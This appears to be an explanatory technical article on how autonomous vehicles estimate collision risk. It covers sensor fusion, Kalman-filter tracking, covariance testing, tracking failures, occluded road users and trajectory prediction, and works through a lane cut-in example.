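# Estimating collision risk in autonomous vehicles from trajectory prediction and fused sensor data

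## What a collision-risk estimate is and how a vehicle makes one

An autonomous vehicle's software reads its sensors, plans a path a few seconds ahead, and controls the steering, brakes and throttle. Many times a second, it also checks whether the planned path could end in a collision. A collision-risk estimate is the numerical result of that check. It may be a time (three seconds to impact if nothing changes), a probability (a 20% chance of a collision in the next five seconds), or a probability weighted by the harm the collision would do. Engineers call the vehicle that makes the estimate the ego vehicle, to tell it apart from the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it.

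If the software knew everyone's exact position and could reliably forecast their movements, it could calculate whether two vehicles would collide and would not need probabilities. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) lists four obstacles: sensors have a limited range, physical obstructions block their view, measurements contain noise, and the data contain no direct information about what other road users intend to do. Better hardware helps with noise and range but much less with intentions, since no sensor can measure a lane change that a driver has not yet begun.

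Collision-risk estimation is older than driverless cars. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, credit the time-to-collision measure to Hayward in 1972. Traffic researchers were then studying near-misses between human drivers, and carmakers later adopted such measures for driver assistance. Satellite operators face a similar problem when two tracked objects with uncertain orbits approach each other, and they also compute a collision probability before deciding whether to move a satellite.

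### From sensors to brakes

The three main kinds of sensor collect different information. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes all three in its overview of its sixth-generation vehicle system. Cameras record details needed to interpret a scene, such as road signs and the colour of a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a cloud of three-dimensional points with accurate distances, and it works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, velocity and size, and keeps working in rain and snow. The claims about performance in bad weather are Waymo's own, but using the three sensors for these purposes is common across the industry.

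Software combines the sensors' measurements into one estimate, such as "a car, 30 metres ahead, moving at 10 metres per second". This step is called sensor fusion. Lidar is very good at measuring depth and shape, while cameras pick out visual features, so combining them gives more confidence about what an object is and where it is (Waymo, 2021). The software also has to work out which measurements in successive scans belong to the same object. It then keeps a running estimate, called a track, of that object's state, meaning its position, heading, speed and sometimes acceleration at one moment.

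Collision risk depends on where road users will go, but a track describes only the present. A trajectory predictor therefore takes the tracks, often with a map, and produces possible future paths for each road user. Each distinct manoeuvre it considers, such as keeping the lane or turning left, is called a mode and has its own probability. The horizon is how far into the future the prediction extends.

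Next, the software compares the predicted paths with the ego vehicle's plan, moment by moment, and identifies any times when the outlines of two vehicles would touch. It uses this comparison to calculate the collision risk. If the risk is too high, the planner picks another path or the vehicle brakes.

*A Probabilistic Approach to Collision Risk Estimation for Passenger Vehicles* (Jansson and Gustafsson, 2002) describes an early prototype, a Volvo V70 with one radar and one lidar, each updating ten times a second. The sensors measured the distance to an object, how fast that distance was changing, and the object's direction. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that updates an estimate as measurements arrive, turned these into position, velocity and turning rate, each with a stated error. The software then computed the probability that the two vehicles would overlap at each of a series of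 future instants, and applied full braking if the highest probability passed a threshold.

This car gave some false alarms when they drove it in real traffic with the braking disabled. All of them seemed to come from erroneous measurements, false targets, or badly started tracks at the beginning of the processing chain, so a more exact probability formula at the end would not have removed them.

Current vehicles still follow the same order, though the steps are less clearly separated. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. A second component predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the ego vehicle, and a separate onboard validation layer checks those paths. The components also exchange learned numerical representations that can't be read directly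 as "car" or "speed", and training adjusts the components together. Waymo gives no formula or threshold for the validation step, so it is unclear whether that layer computes a collision probability.

### Putting numbers on uncertainty

If the track places another car's rear bumper 30 m ahead, the true distance might be 29.6 m or 30.3 m. A probability distribution over the state represents this uncertainty by assigning a probability to every range of possible values. Its mean, the average of those values weighted by probability, serves as the central estimate. Its standard deviation measures the typical size of the error in that estimate.

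Many methods assume a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which the true value lies within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. With a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the bumper is between 29 m and 31 m away about 95% of the time, if the stated standard deviation is right.

A state has several components, and their errors often go together. If a tracker works out speed from successive positions, a latest position that is too far ahead also makes the speed come out too high. The covariance matrix holds this information. For position $p$ and speed $v$ along the road it is

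$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_p^2 & \sigma_{pv} \\ \sigma_{pv} & \sigma_v^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the squared standard deviations, or variances. The off-diagonal entry $\sigma_{pv}$ is the covariance of the two errors. It is positive if the errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if there is neither tendency.

This matters as soon as anyone predicts. A car that holds its speed will be at $p + vt$ after $t$ seconds, and the variance of that position is

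$$\sigma_p^2 + 2t\,\sigma_{pv} + t^2\sigma_v^2$$

If the position and speed estimates have standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s and zero covariance, the predicted position three seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 1.6 m. This is about three times its initial value, and nearly all of the growth comes from the speed error. A covariance of +0.125 m²/s raises the predicted standard deviation to 1.8 m, and one of −0.125 m²/s lowers it to 1.3 m. Software that keeps the standard deviations but discards the covariance will therefore underestimate the spread of future positions when the covariance is positive and overestimate it when the covariance is negative.

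### The cut-in case

One traffic situation shows most of the difficulties. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. Another car is in the next lane, driving in the same direction at 10 m/s, and its rear bumper is 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The lane centres are 3.5 m apart. Both cars are 2.0 m wide and 4.5 m long. The predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to the other car keeping its lane and 0.2 to it moving into the ego vehicle's lane, a manoeuvre called a cut-in.

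If both cars hold their speeds, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second, so the ego vehicle's front bumper draws level with the other car's rear bumper after 3.0 s. To get fully past, the ego vehicle must gain 30 m plus two car lengths, or 39 m, which takes 3.9 s. The cars' centres are 3.5 m apart laterally, which leaves 1.5 m of clear space between the cars.

The outcome of a cut-in therefore depends on when the other car covers that 1.5 m. If it does so within the first 3.0 s, the ego vehicle hits its rear. Between 3.0 s and 3.9 s, the sides of the cars collide, and after that the other car merges behind the ego vehicle.

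A single bell curve describes this situation badly because neither manoeuvre ends at the average final position over the two modes, which is 0.7 m from the centre of the other car's lane. Predictors therefore keep the modes separate.

### Four quantities that go by the name of risk

Engineers and researchers use "collision risk" loosely for several quantities with different units and uses. The table gives their values in the cut-in case under the simplest assumptions: the ego vehicle plans to hold 20 m/s, the states contain no error, and a car that cuts in always closes the 1.5 m in less than 3.0 s.

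| Quantity | Question it answers | Value in the cut-in case |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | How long until the two touch, if they keep to an assumed motion? | 3.0 s if the car cuts in, infinite if it keeps its lane |
| Overlap probability | How likely are the outlines to overlap at one given instant? | 0 at 2 s, 0.2 at 3.5 s, 0 at 5 s |
| Manoeuvre collision probability | How likely is a collision at any time within the horizon? | 0.2 for a horizon of 5 s |
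| Risk | How much harm should one expect? | 0.2 × the severity of a rear-end impact at 10 m/s |

In the simplest situation, one car behind another, time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. This calculation assumes that both speeds stay constant, and it does not include a probability. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, makes the same assumption. It legally defines time-to-collision as the time before those involved would collide, given their paths, "if their speeds would not change".

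TTC depends on the assumed motion. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, point out that TTC becomes infinite whenever the motion model predicts no contact, which happens often outside car-following. In the cut-in case, for example, until the other car starts to drift sideways, a constant-velocity model predicts that it will stay in its lane. TTC is then infinite, even though the predictor gives a one-in-five chance of a cut-in.

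The table shows zero at 5 s, even though a cut-in would have caused a crash two seconds earlier, because the calculation lets the cars pass through each other and the ego vehicle would be 11 m clear by then. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) object more generally in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* that an overlap probability leaves out every path that has already entered and left the ego vehicle's outline. It therefore cannot be used to answer their starting question, "What is the probability of collision within the next three seconds?"

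Adding up the overlap probability over time does not give a collision probability. In the cut-in case, the outlines overlap with probability 0.2 for 0.9 s, so the sum is 0.18 seconds, which is a duration. Halving the closing speed would double the overlap time, and therefore the sum, without making a collision more likely.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines its target as the probability of a collision at any time within the horizon, which is the manoeuvre collision probability. However, its formula appears to integrate an overlap probability over time. The formula matches this definition only if the integrand is the probability per second of a first contact.

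Most people think of collision risk as the manoeuvre collision probability, which means little unless its time horizon is also given. In the cut-in case, the probability is zero if the horizon is 2.5 s instead of 5 s, because the ego vehicle has not reached the other car by then.

In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk in the strict sense as expected severity, which is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For a single kind of collision, this reduces to probability times severity. They also note that if severity is constant, only the collision probability is left to compute, which helps explain why "risk" and "probability" are so often used interchangeably. The two differ when a plan changes how severe an impact would be but not how likely it is. For instance, if harm grows with the square of the closing speed,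 a plan that slows an impact from 10 m/s to 5 m/s cuts the risk to a quarter, even if the collision probability stays at 0.2.

### What the figure depends on

All of these values assume that the ego vehicle continues at 20 m/s. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction* includes this assumption in its notation, $P(\text{collision} \mid \text{plan})$, the probability of a collision given the planned path. Suppose the ego vehicle instead brakes immediately, at a mild 2 m/s², until it matches the other car's 10 m/s. This takes 5 s and uses 25 m of the 30 m gap. The manoeuvre collision probability falls from 0.2 to zero, even though nothing about the other car has changed. A traffic situation therefore has a separate collision probability for each plan, and the vehicle can compare these probabilities to choose between plans.

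The collision probability depends just as much on the prediction model. On the same road at the same moment, a predictor that gave the cut-in a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2 would produce a collision probability of 0.05. The other driver may already have decided to change lanes, but the 0.2 reflects only what the software can infer from the track and the map. If a camera then picks up a flashing indicator, the figure may jump to 0.7 even though the driver's intention has not changed. The collision probability therefore describes the ego vehicle's information as well as the road. A single outcome can hardly prove it wrong, because a car with a 0.2 probability of cutting in will sometimes cut in.

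The plan and the prediction can also influence each other, which simple calculations ignore. In their test cases, Tolksdorf and colleagues let each vehicle move as if the other were not there. In real traffic, the driver in the next lane may see the ego vehicle coming up fast and wait, in which case 0.2 is too high. If the ego vehicle slows down to be safe, the same driver may decide to use the growing gap, making a cut-in more likely than predicted.

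## Combining sensors into one tracked object with a stated error

The cut-in case assumed that the other car's rear bumper was known to be 30 m ahead and its centre 3.5 m to the side. A real vehicle has to estimate both distances, and each of its sensors measures one more accurately than the other. Suppose the radar's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the road and 1.0 m across it, and the camera's have 2.0 m along and 0.3 m across. These numbers are illustrative, but radar does measure sideways position poorly. Iyer, Roberts and Ayanian (2026), in *ModTrack*, assume an angular error of 1.8 degrees for automotive radar, which gives a sideways error of 0.94 m at 30 m.

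If the two sensors' errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine their measurements $z_1$ and $z_2$ is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2 + z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

Along the road, the radar gets 94% of the weight and the combined standard deviation is 0.49 m. If the radar reads 30.4 m and the camera 28.0 m, the fused distance is 30.3 m. Across the road, the camera gets 92% of the weight and the combined standard deviation is 0.29 m. In each direction, fusion is barely more accurate than the better sensor alone. Its benefit here is that it gives one estimate that is accurate in both directions.

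### The tracking cycle

A tracker repeats the same cycle whenever a sensor delivers data. The first step, detection, turns the raw data into candidate objects. Usually a neural network draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Simpler systems look for clusters of points. *Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Collision Detection Using Trajectory Prediction and Geometric Intersection Analysis* (Al-Shimaysawee, Al-Dabbagh and Jabbar, 2026) describes one such system, which uses roadside lidar. It removes the ground and the static background, then starts an object wherever a point has at least five neighbours within 1.5 m.

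The tracker also predicts where each existing track should be by now. In a Kalman filter, with $\mu$ for the estimated state and $\Sigma$ for its covariance, the prediction is

$$\bar{\mu} = A\mu, \qquad \bar{\Sigma} = A\Sigma A^\top + Q$$

The matrix $A$ is the motion model. For constant velocity, it adds speed times elapsed time to the position. $Q$ adds variance for everything the motion model leaves out, such as braking and steering.

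Next comes matching. For each pair of a detection $z$ and a track, the tracker computes the difference between measurement and prediction, which engineers call the innovation, and compares it with the difference it should expect:

$$\tilde{z} = z - C\bar{\mu}, \qquad S = C\bar{\Sigma}C^\top + R, \qquad d^2 = \tilde{z}^\top S^{-1}\tilde{z}$$

Here $C$ picks out the components that the sensor measures, $R$ is the measurement covariance, and $S$ is the expected innovation covariance. The distance $d$ is measured in standard deviations. The tracker rejects pairs whose $d^2$ exceeds a threshold, called the gate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives 9.21 as the gate that keeps 99% of correct matches when the sensor measures two quantities.

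In the cut-in case, suppose the track's predicted sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The gate then reaches 1.3 m to either side for a fused measurement and 3.2 m for radar alone. The centre of the next lane is only 3.5 m away, so a tracker that loses camera data can easily confuse cars driving side by side.

When several detections fall inside the gates of several tracks, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total distance. Current systems still use this old method. *Foundation4D* (2026) presents a learned perception model for autonomous vehicles, but links its detections into tracks with a constant-velocity Kalman filter, a distance gate and Hungarian matching. That tracker runs offline and corrects earlier frames using later ones, which a moving vehicle does not yet have.

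Once a detection has a track, the filter updates the state:

$$K = \bar{\Sigma}C^\top S^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \bar{\mu} + K\tilde{z}, \qquad \Sigma = (I - KC)\bar{\Sigma}$$

This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction as one of the two sources. If the predicted distance is 30.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.50 m, and the fused measurement is 30.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.49 m, the gain $K$ is 0.52. The new estimate is 30.15 m with a standard deviation of 0.35 m. If $Q$ were zero, the standard deviation would keep shrinking with every scan until the filter gave almost no weight to new measurements, including those that show the start of a lane change.

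Even a well-tuned filter needs time to detect a cut-in. Radar measures speed only along its line of sight, so the tracker must estimate the sideways speed of a car ahead mostly from successive positions. At ten scans a second, a straight line fitted to half a second of fused positions gives that speed with a standard deviation of 0.69 m/s. A full second of positions reduces this to 0.27 m/s. A car that closes the 1.5 m in just under 3.0 s averages about 0.5 m/s sideways, so the tracker cannot distinguish this manoeuvre from noise in the first half second.

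In the last step of each cycle, the tracker updates its list of tracks. A detection that matches no track may be a new road user or a false alarm, so the tracker opens a tentative track and confirms it after further matches. On radar data with frames 0.2 s apart, Iyer and colleagues confirm a track after two matches, mark it as lost after three misses in a row, and delete it if it stays lost for more than five frames. Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues delete a track after five missed scans, or 0.5 s. In that time, the ego vehicle in the cut-in case closes 5 m of the 30 m gap. Confirming tracks quickly and deleting them slowly produces phantom objects and needless braking, while the opposite settings lose real cars.

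### Where to combine the sensors

A system can combine raw data before detecting objects by projecting lidar points, radar returns and image pixels into one coordinate frame. It can then derive the measurement covariance from known properties of the sensors, which is an advantage for risk estimation. However, this method is sensitive to sensor alignment. For example, with a camera mounted 1.5 m above the road, the system can estimate a car's distance from how far below the horizon its tyres appear. If the camera tilts by 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees), the estimated distance to a car 30 m away shifts by about 0.6 m in either direction, depending on the tilt.

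Many current vehicles combine learned features instead. A neural network turns each sensor's data into arrays of numbers, places them on a top-down grid of the road, called a bird's-eye view, and detects objects from the merged grid. Gammelli and colleagues recommend this method within a single vehicle because it gives the most accuracy for the amount of data moved. Its weakness is that it typically outputs only a box and a confidence score, without the error in the object's position. A car detected with a score of 0.9 could be 0.2 m or 2 m from its estimated position.

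The third option is to merge boxes or finished tracks that each source has produced separately. Tracks come with covariances, but the sources may share errors that those covariances do not include. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm for Multi-Source Bird's Eye View* (2025) merges boxes with a Kalman filter whose state includes width, length and heading, so its covariance also covers errors in size and orientation.

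*ModTrack* uses neural networks only for detection. It converts every detection into a position with a covariance, then uses explicit formulas for fusion and tracking. On WildTrack, a dataset of pedestrians filmed by seven cameras, it scored 95.5 out of 100 for identifying each person consistently over time, more than 21 points above earlier modular systems and close to the best fully learned ones. But when Iyer and colleagues replaced all the detection covariances with one fixed matrix, the score fell only to 95.0. Tracking scores evidently depend little on the quality of the covariance, but collision probability depends on it directly, so a high tracking score is weak evidence that a tracker is fit for estimating risk.

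The same three researchers then trained a detector to state its own errors. Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026), in *CalibTrack*, add a small network that takes ten facts about each detection, among them its estimated distance, box shape and confidence, and outputs a covariance $\hat{R}$. Training compares it with the actual error $e$ of the detection and minimises the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top \hat{R}^{-1} e + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det \hat{R}$$

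The first term is large when the network predicts a small covariance but the error is large. The second grows with the covariance, which penalizes the network for always predicting high uncertainty. A good average can still hide overconfidence in rain and underconfidence in sunshine. Roberts and colleagues therefore add penalties, computed separately for each condition, that push the average squared error towards its expected value and the share of errors inside the predicted ellipses towards the correct level.

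The learned covariances gave better average tracking than covariances scaled by confidence score across simulated bad weather, image noise and camera failures. They also did better on WildTrack than a much simpler fix, multiplying all of *ModTrack*'s covariances by one constant, but on a second, synthetic dataset the result depended on the tracker and the metric. Two limits matter for cars. The tests tracked pedestrians with fixed cameras, and training included only detections within 3 m of a true position, so the covariances describe ordinary errors but not gross ones.

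### Testing the stated error

The standard test of a covariance is the normalized estimation error squared, or NEES:

$$\epsilon = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$$

where $e$ is the true state minus the estimated one. If the covariance is right, the average of $\epsilon$ equals the number of components in the state, which is 2 for a position on the road. A higher average means the tracker is overconfident, and a lower one means it is underconfident. A tracker that states half the true standard deviation in both directions would average 8. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes the usual decision rule, which takes upper and lower bounds from the chi-squared distribution and declares the filter inconsistent if the average falls outside them.

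*ModTrack* fails this test because its stated errors are too large. Its average was 0.46 over 879 matched tracks on WildTrack, where the bounds were 1.87 and 2.13, and 0.38 on the synthetic dataset. Iyer and colleagues call the covariances "slightly over-dispersed", but that seems too mild, since these averages imply stated standard deviations more than twice the real errors. The test also excluded tracks more than 1 m from a true pedestrian, whose errors would have raised the average. Overstating errors is not a safe default, because it can lower a computed collision probability as well as raise it.

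Computing NEES requires the true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that this restricts it to simulation or to tests with an external reference system. On the road, a vehicle can instead monitor the $d^2$ from the matching step, whose average should equal the number of measured quantities. This check misses errors that all the sensors share. If every sensor places the other car 0.5 m too far left, the track settles there too, so predictions agree with measurements and $d^2$ looks normal.

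### How tracks go wrong

**Wrong matches.** If the tracker assigns a detection of a motorcycle to the slower car beside it, the car's track shifts sideways and gains a sideways speed that the car does not have. The track's stated covariance still shrinks, because the update to $\Sigma$ does not depend on the measured value. The error shows up later as a jump in position, a run of large innovations, or two tracks that swap identities.

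One remedy is joint probabilistic data association, which Gammelli and colleagues explain. It updates the track with all plausible detections, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the spread between them to the covariance. If two equally likely matches would put the car 1 m apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the combined standard deviation is 0.54 m.

**Shared errors.** Inverse-variance weighting assumes independent errors. If a camera measurement with an error of 0.3 m is counted twice, perhaps once directly and once within another module's track, the formula gives an error of 0.21 m even though the estimate has not improved. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a general version of this example, in which two copies of an estimate with variance 1 appear to yield variance 0.5. A sign of this problem is a normalized estimation error squared (NEES)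 above its expected value, which in this example would be double.

Covariance intersection is the standard remedy when nobody knows how far two estimates share errors. It combines them as

$$\Sigma_{CI}^{-1} = \omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}, \qquad \mu_{CI} = \Sigma_{CI}\left(\omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2\right)$$

with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the result as small as possible. Because the weights add up to one, two copies of a 0.3 m estimate give 0.3 m. If both inputs state their own errors honestly, the result is never overconfident, whatever the correlation. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) uses it for tracks received by radio from other vehicles, which may rest on some of the same information as the ego vehicle's own.

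This safety makes the stated error larger. With $\omega$ chosen to minimise the sum of the two variances, covariance intersection of the radar and camera in the cut-in case gives an error of 0.61 m along the road and 0.47 m across it, instead of 0.49 m and 0.29 m. The error across the road is larger than the camera's alone. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) also gives an example in which the bound is very conservative.

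Engineers can do better if they know where the shared error comes from. *ModTrack* splits each covariance into an independent part and a part from calibration that all sensors share, fuses only the independent parts, and adds the shared part back once. If 0.2 m of the camera's 0.3 m error comes from calibration, two such cameras have a combined error of about 0.25 m, and adding more cameras can't reduce it below 0.2 m.

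A position covariance does not cover errors in class or heading. Some trackers, including *ModTrack*, choose their motion settings by class, so a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian gets the wrong expected motion. Heading errors are especially harmful to risk estimates. If the software predicts motion along the estimated heading, an error of 5 degrees gives a car at 10 m/s a false sideways speed of 0.87 m/s. The car would seem to close a 1.5 m sideways gap in 1.7 s, and the ego vehicle would brake for a cut-in that is not happening. A heading error shows up as a mismatch between the box's orientation and the track's direction of motion, and a class error as a label that keeps changing between scans.

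Processing delay means that a measurement is already out of date when the software uses it. The system of Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues needs 97.4 ms on average to process a scan, and *ModTrack* took 548 ms per frame on its seven-camera data. In the cut-in case, the gap shrinks by about 1 m during the first delay and 5.5 m during the second. Software that treats the old distance as current overstates the gap by that amount, and even the smaller error is twice the fused standard deviation. This fault is fairly easy to recognise because the innovations of a delayed sensor keep the same sign and grow with relative speed.

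A tracker can correct for late data by stamping each measurement with the time it was taken, keeping a short history of states, inserting the late measurement at the right point and recomputing forward from there. It then has to predict the track ahead to the moment when the brakes would act. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the collision probability as a function of delay. The delay in that paper is the time a remote human operator takes to answer a question from the vehicle, but the same calculation works for slow software.

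When rain affects only the camera, its innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values) grow while the radar's stay normal. The filter can then increase the camera's noise covariance $R$ and give the radar more weight until the rain stops. Heavy rain or fog is harder to handle because it degrades cameras and lidar together. Both may miss the same car, so when neither detects one, the second sensor adds little evidence that the road is clear.

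Misalignment can also affect all the sensors at once, for instance when an error in the ego vehicle's estimated heading rotates every measurement. A heading error of half a degree shifts the measured position of a car 30 m away by 0.26 m sideways, nearly as much as the total fused error. Innovations reveal one misaligned sensor among several aligned ones, but a rotation common to all of them can go unnoticed. Detecting it requires an outside reference, such as a surveyed map.

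### Road users without a track

All of these failures concern objects that the vehicle has at least detected. A road user without a track adds nothing to the risk figure, however close it may be. Whether an object is there at all is a separate uncertainty from where it is, and some trackers give each track an existence probability $r$ to represent it. If the sensor detects a real object with probability $p_D$ and a scan finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the existence probability to

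$$r' = \frac{r\,(1-p_D)}{1 - r\,p_D}$$

With $p_D = 0.9$, a single miss takes $r$ from 0.9 to 0.47, and a second takes it to 0.08. With the 0.2 collision probability of the cut-in case, the risk from that car falls from 0.18 to 0.09 and then to 0.02. This drop is reasonable if the car was a false detection, but badly wrong if a truck has just moved in front of it, because the sensor could not see the car. The tracker should set $p_D$ near zero for places the sensor cannot see, which keeps $r$ near 0.9 and lets only the position uncertainty grow.

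This helps with cars that disappear from view, but not with those the vehicle has never seen. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions between Waymo vehicles and road users hidden behind larger vehicles, and describes software that plans for possible hidden vehicles. The software computes every position a hidden vehicle could reach, given limits on its speed and acceleration, and accepts a plan only if the ego vehicle could still avoid all of those positions.

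In one simulation, a car approached the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s and maximum braking of 5 m/s². The crest cut the view ahead from 50 m to 15 m. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 22.5 m, so a planner that considered only visible vehicles could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. A second version added a safety check to the same planner. It stopped in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then sped up until the check intervened again. The third version planned for possible hidden cars from the start and slowed down early and smoothly.

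Even with smoother driving, caution slows the car down. To stop within 15 m at that braking rate, the car can go no faster than about 12 m/s, even if it reacts instantly. It therefore crosses every such crest about a fifth below its target speed, although the car it slows down for is almost never there. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) compares its own learned risk map with a method that makes this slowdown explicit by converting the risk from imagined road users into a speed limit.

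Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee of collision avoidance holds only if hidden drivers obey the traffic rules and the sensors detect everything in view. The vehicle can be somewhat less cautious if it remembers what it saw earlier. For example, if it saw that a stretch of road was empty one second ago, a car limited to 20 m/s can have travelled at most 20 m into it since then.

Their method also treats a hidden car as something to avoid whether the chance that it is there is one in ten or one in a million. To calculate a collision probability, the software would need an existence probability for a car that no sensor has detected. That number has to come from traffic statistics for similar places, and the collision probability is proportional to it. If the existence probability is one in 10,000, the hidden car would add at most 0.0001 to the risk figure, even if a collision would be certain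 were the car there. A planner that brakes above some probability threshold would then probably drive over the crest at full speed.

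## Predicting where other road users will go

The simplest predictor assumes that a tracked car keeps its current velocity. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they look, partly because of the speed error described in the first section and partly because drivers accelerate and brake.

How fast it grows depends on how long an acceleration lasts. If the acceleration changes at random from moment to moment, with strength $q$, the variance of the predicted position is

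$$\sigma_p^2 + t^2\sigma_v^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,q\,t^3$$

If the car instead holds one unknown acceleration with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the variance is

$$\sigma_p^2 + t^2\sigma_v^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\sigma_a^2\,t^4$$

Both formulas leave out covariances between the initial errors. Suppose the initial errors are 0.35 m and 0.5 m/s, and acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². If the car's acceleration changes randomly every 0.1 s, the changes largely cancel out ($q$ is 0.1 m²/s³), and the predicted position has a standard deviation of 1.8 m after 3 s and 3.2 m after 5 s. If the acceleration stays constant, the standard deviations are 4.8 m and 12.8 m. Many trackers assume rapidly changing acceleration, which works well over the 0.1 s between scans. But drivers usually brake for a second or more, so this assumption can greatly understate the uncertainty of a 5-second prediction.

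A constant-acceleration model is meant to remove this error by estimating the acceleration and holding it constant, but this often makes the prediction worse. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) compared the two models on 24,984 scenes from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of driving in six American cities. For predictions six seconds ahead, the constant-velocity model was off by 11.6 m on average and the constant-acceleration model by 30.4 m. A small neural network that used only the road user's own past motion was off by 8.3 m, although the constant-velocity model was more accurate for pedestrians.

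That test estimated acceleration from three positions 0.1 s apart, which greatly amplifies noise. Position errors of 5 mm would produce an acceleration error of 1.2 m/s², which shifts the prediction by 22 m after 6 s. Filtering would improve the estimate, but drivers do not hold an acceleration for 6 s. A car that brakes from 10 m/s at 3 m/s² stops after 3.3 s, after which the constant-acceleration model predicts that it will reverse.

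Neither model handles a cut-in well. After one second of measurements, the tracker in the previous section estimated the other car's sideways speed to within 0.27 m/s, an uncertainty that grows to 0.8 m in sideways position after 3 s. If the car is driving straight, a single bell curve of that width puts the probability of it closing the 1.5 m gap by then at only about 3%, even if one in five drivers in that situation changes lanes.

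### One filter per manoeuvre

An interacting multiple model filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, one for each manoeuvre. Blom and Bar-Shalom described it in 1988. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) apply it to a junction where the other car can go straight, turn left or turn right.

Each cycle begins by allowing for a switch between manoeuvres. If $\mu_i$ is the last probability of manoeuvre $i$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that a car doing $i$ switches to $j$ before the next measurement, the new starting probability is

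$$\bar{c}_j = \sum_i \pi_{ij}\,\mu_i$$

The algorithm blends the filters' states in the same proportions, so each filter starts from an estimate that includes cars that have only just begun its manoeuvre. Every filter then predicts the next measurement and corrects its own state. The manoeuvre probabilities follow from how well each filter predicted:

$$\mu_j = \frac{\Lambda_j\,\bar{c}_j}{\sum_i \Lambda_i\,\bar{c}_i}$$

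Here $\Lambda_j$ is the likelihood of the measurement under manoeuvre $j$. In the cut-in case, suppose the manoeuvre's probability starts at 0.2. One second later, the lane-keeping filter predicts no sideways movement and the cut-in filter predicts 0.5 m, each with an innovation standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the measured movement is 0.5 m, it is four times as likely under a cut-in as under lane keeping, and the probability of a cut-in rises to 0.50. If the car has not moved sideways, the probability falls to 0.06. Without the switching step, a manoeuvre whose probability had dropped to nearly zero would need many scans to recover.

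The filter can also merge its estimates for each manoeuvre into one mean and covariance, adding variance to reflect how much they differ. This helps match detections to tracks, but a risk calculation should keep the manoeuvres separate.

This filter can only respond to motion that has already started. It doesn't account for surrounding traffic, such as a slow lorry that gives the driver behind it a reason to change lanes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, added this kind of information with two neural networks. One takes the recent motion of a car and its neighbours and outputs probabilities for three lane-change manoeuvres. The other outputs a bell curve over accelerations for each manoeuvre and time step, from which the software computes future positions.

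### Inside a learned predictor

Most modern predictors learn to predict motion entirely from recorded traffic. Their inputs are the last one to five seconds of each road user's track (position, heading, speed and class) and a map that represents lanes and crossings as chains of short line segments. Many also use the state of the traffic lights. They usually express positions relative to the road user being predicted, with one axis along its heading, so a left turn looks the same whichever way the street runs.

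An encoder turns each track and each piece of map into a list of numbers. It then updates each list with a weighted sum of the others, an operation called attention. The network learns during training how to compute the weights from the scene. After several rounds, the list for a car also contains information about the lorry in front of it and where the car's lane ends.

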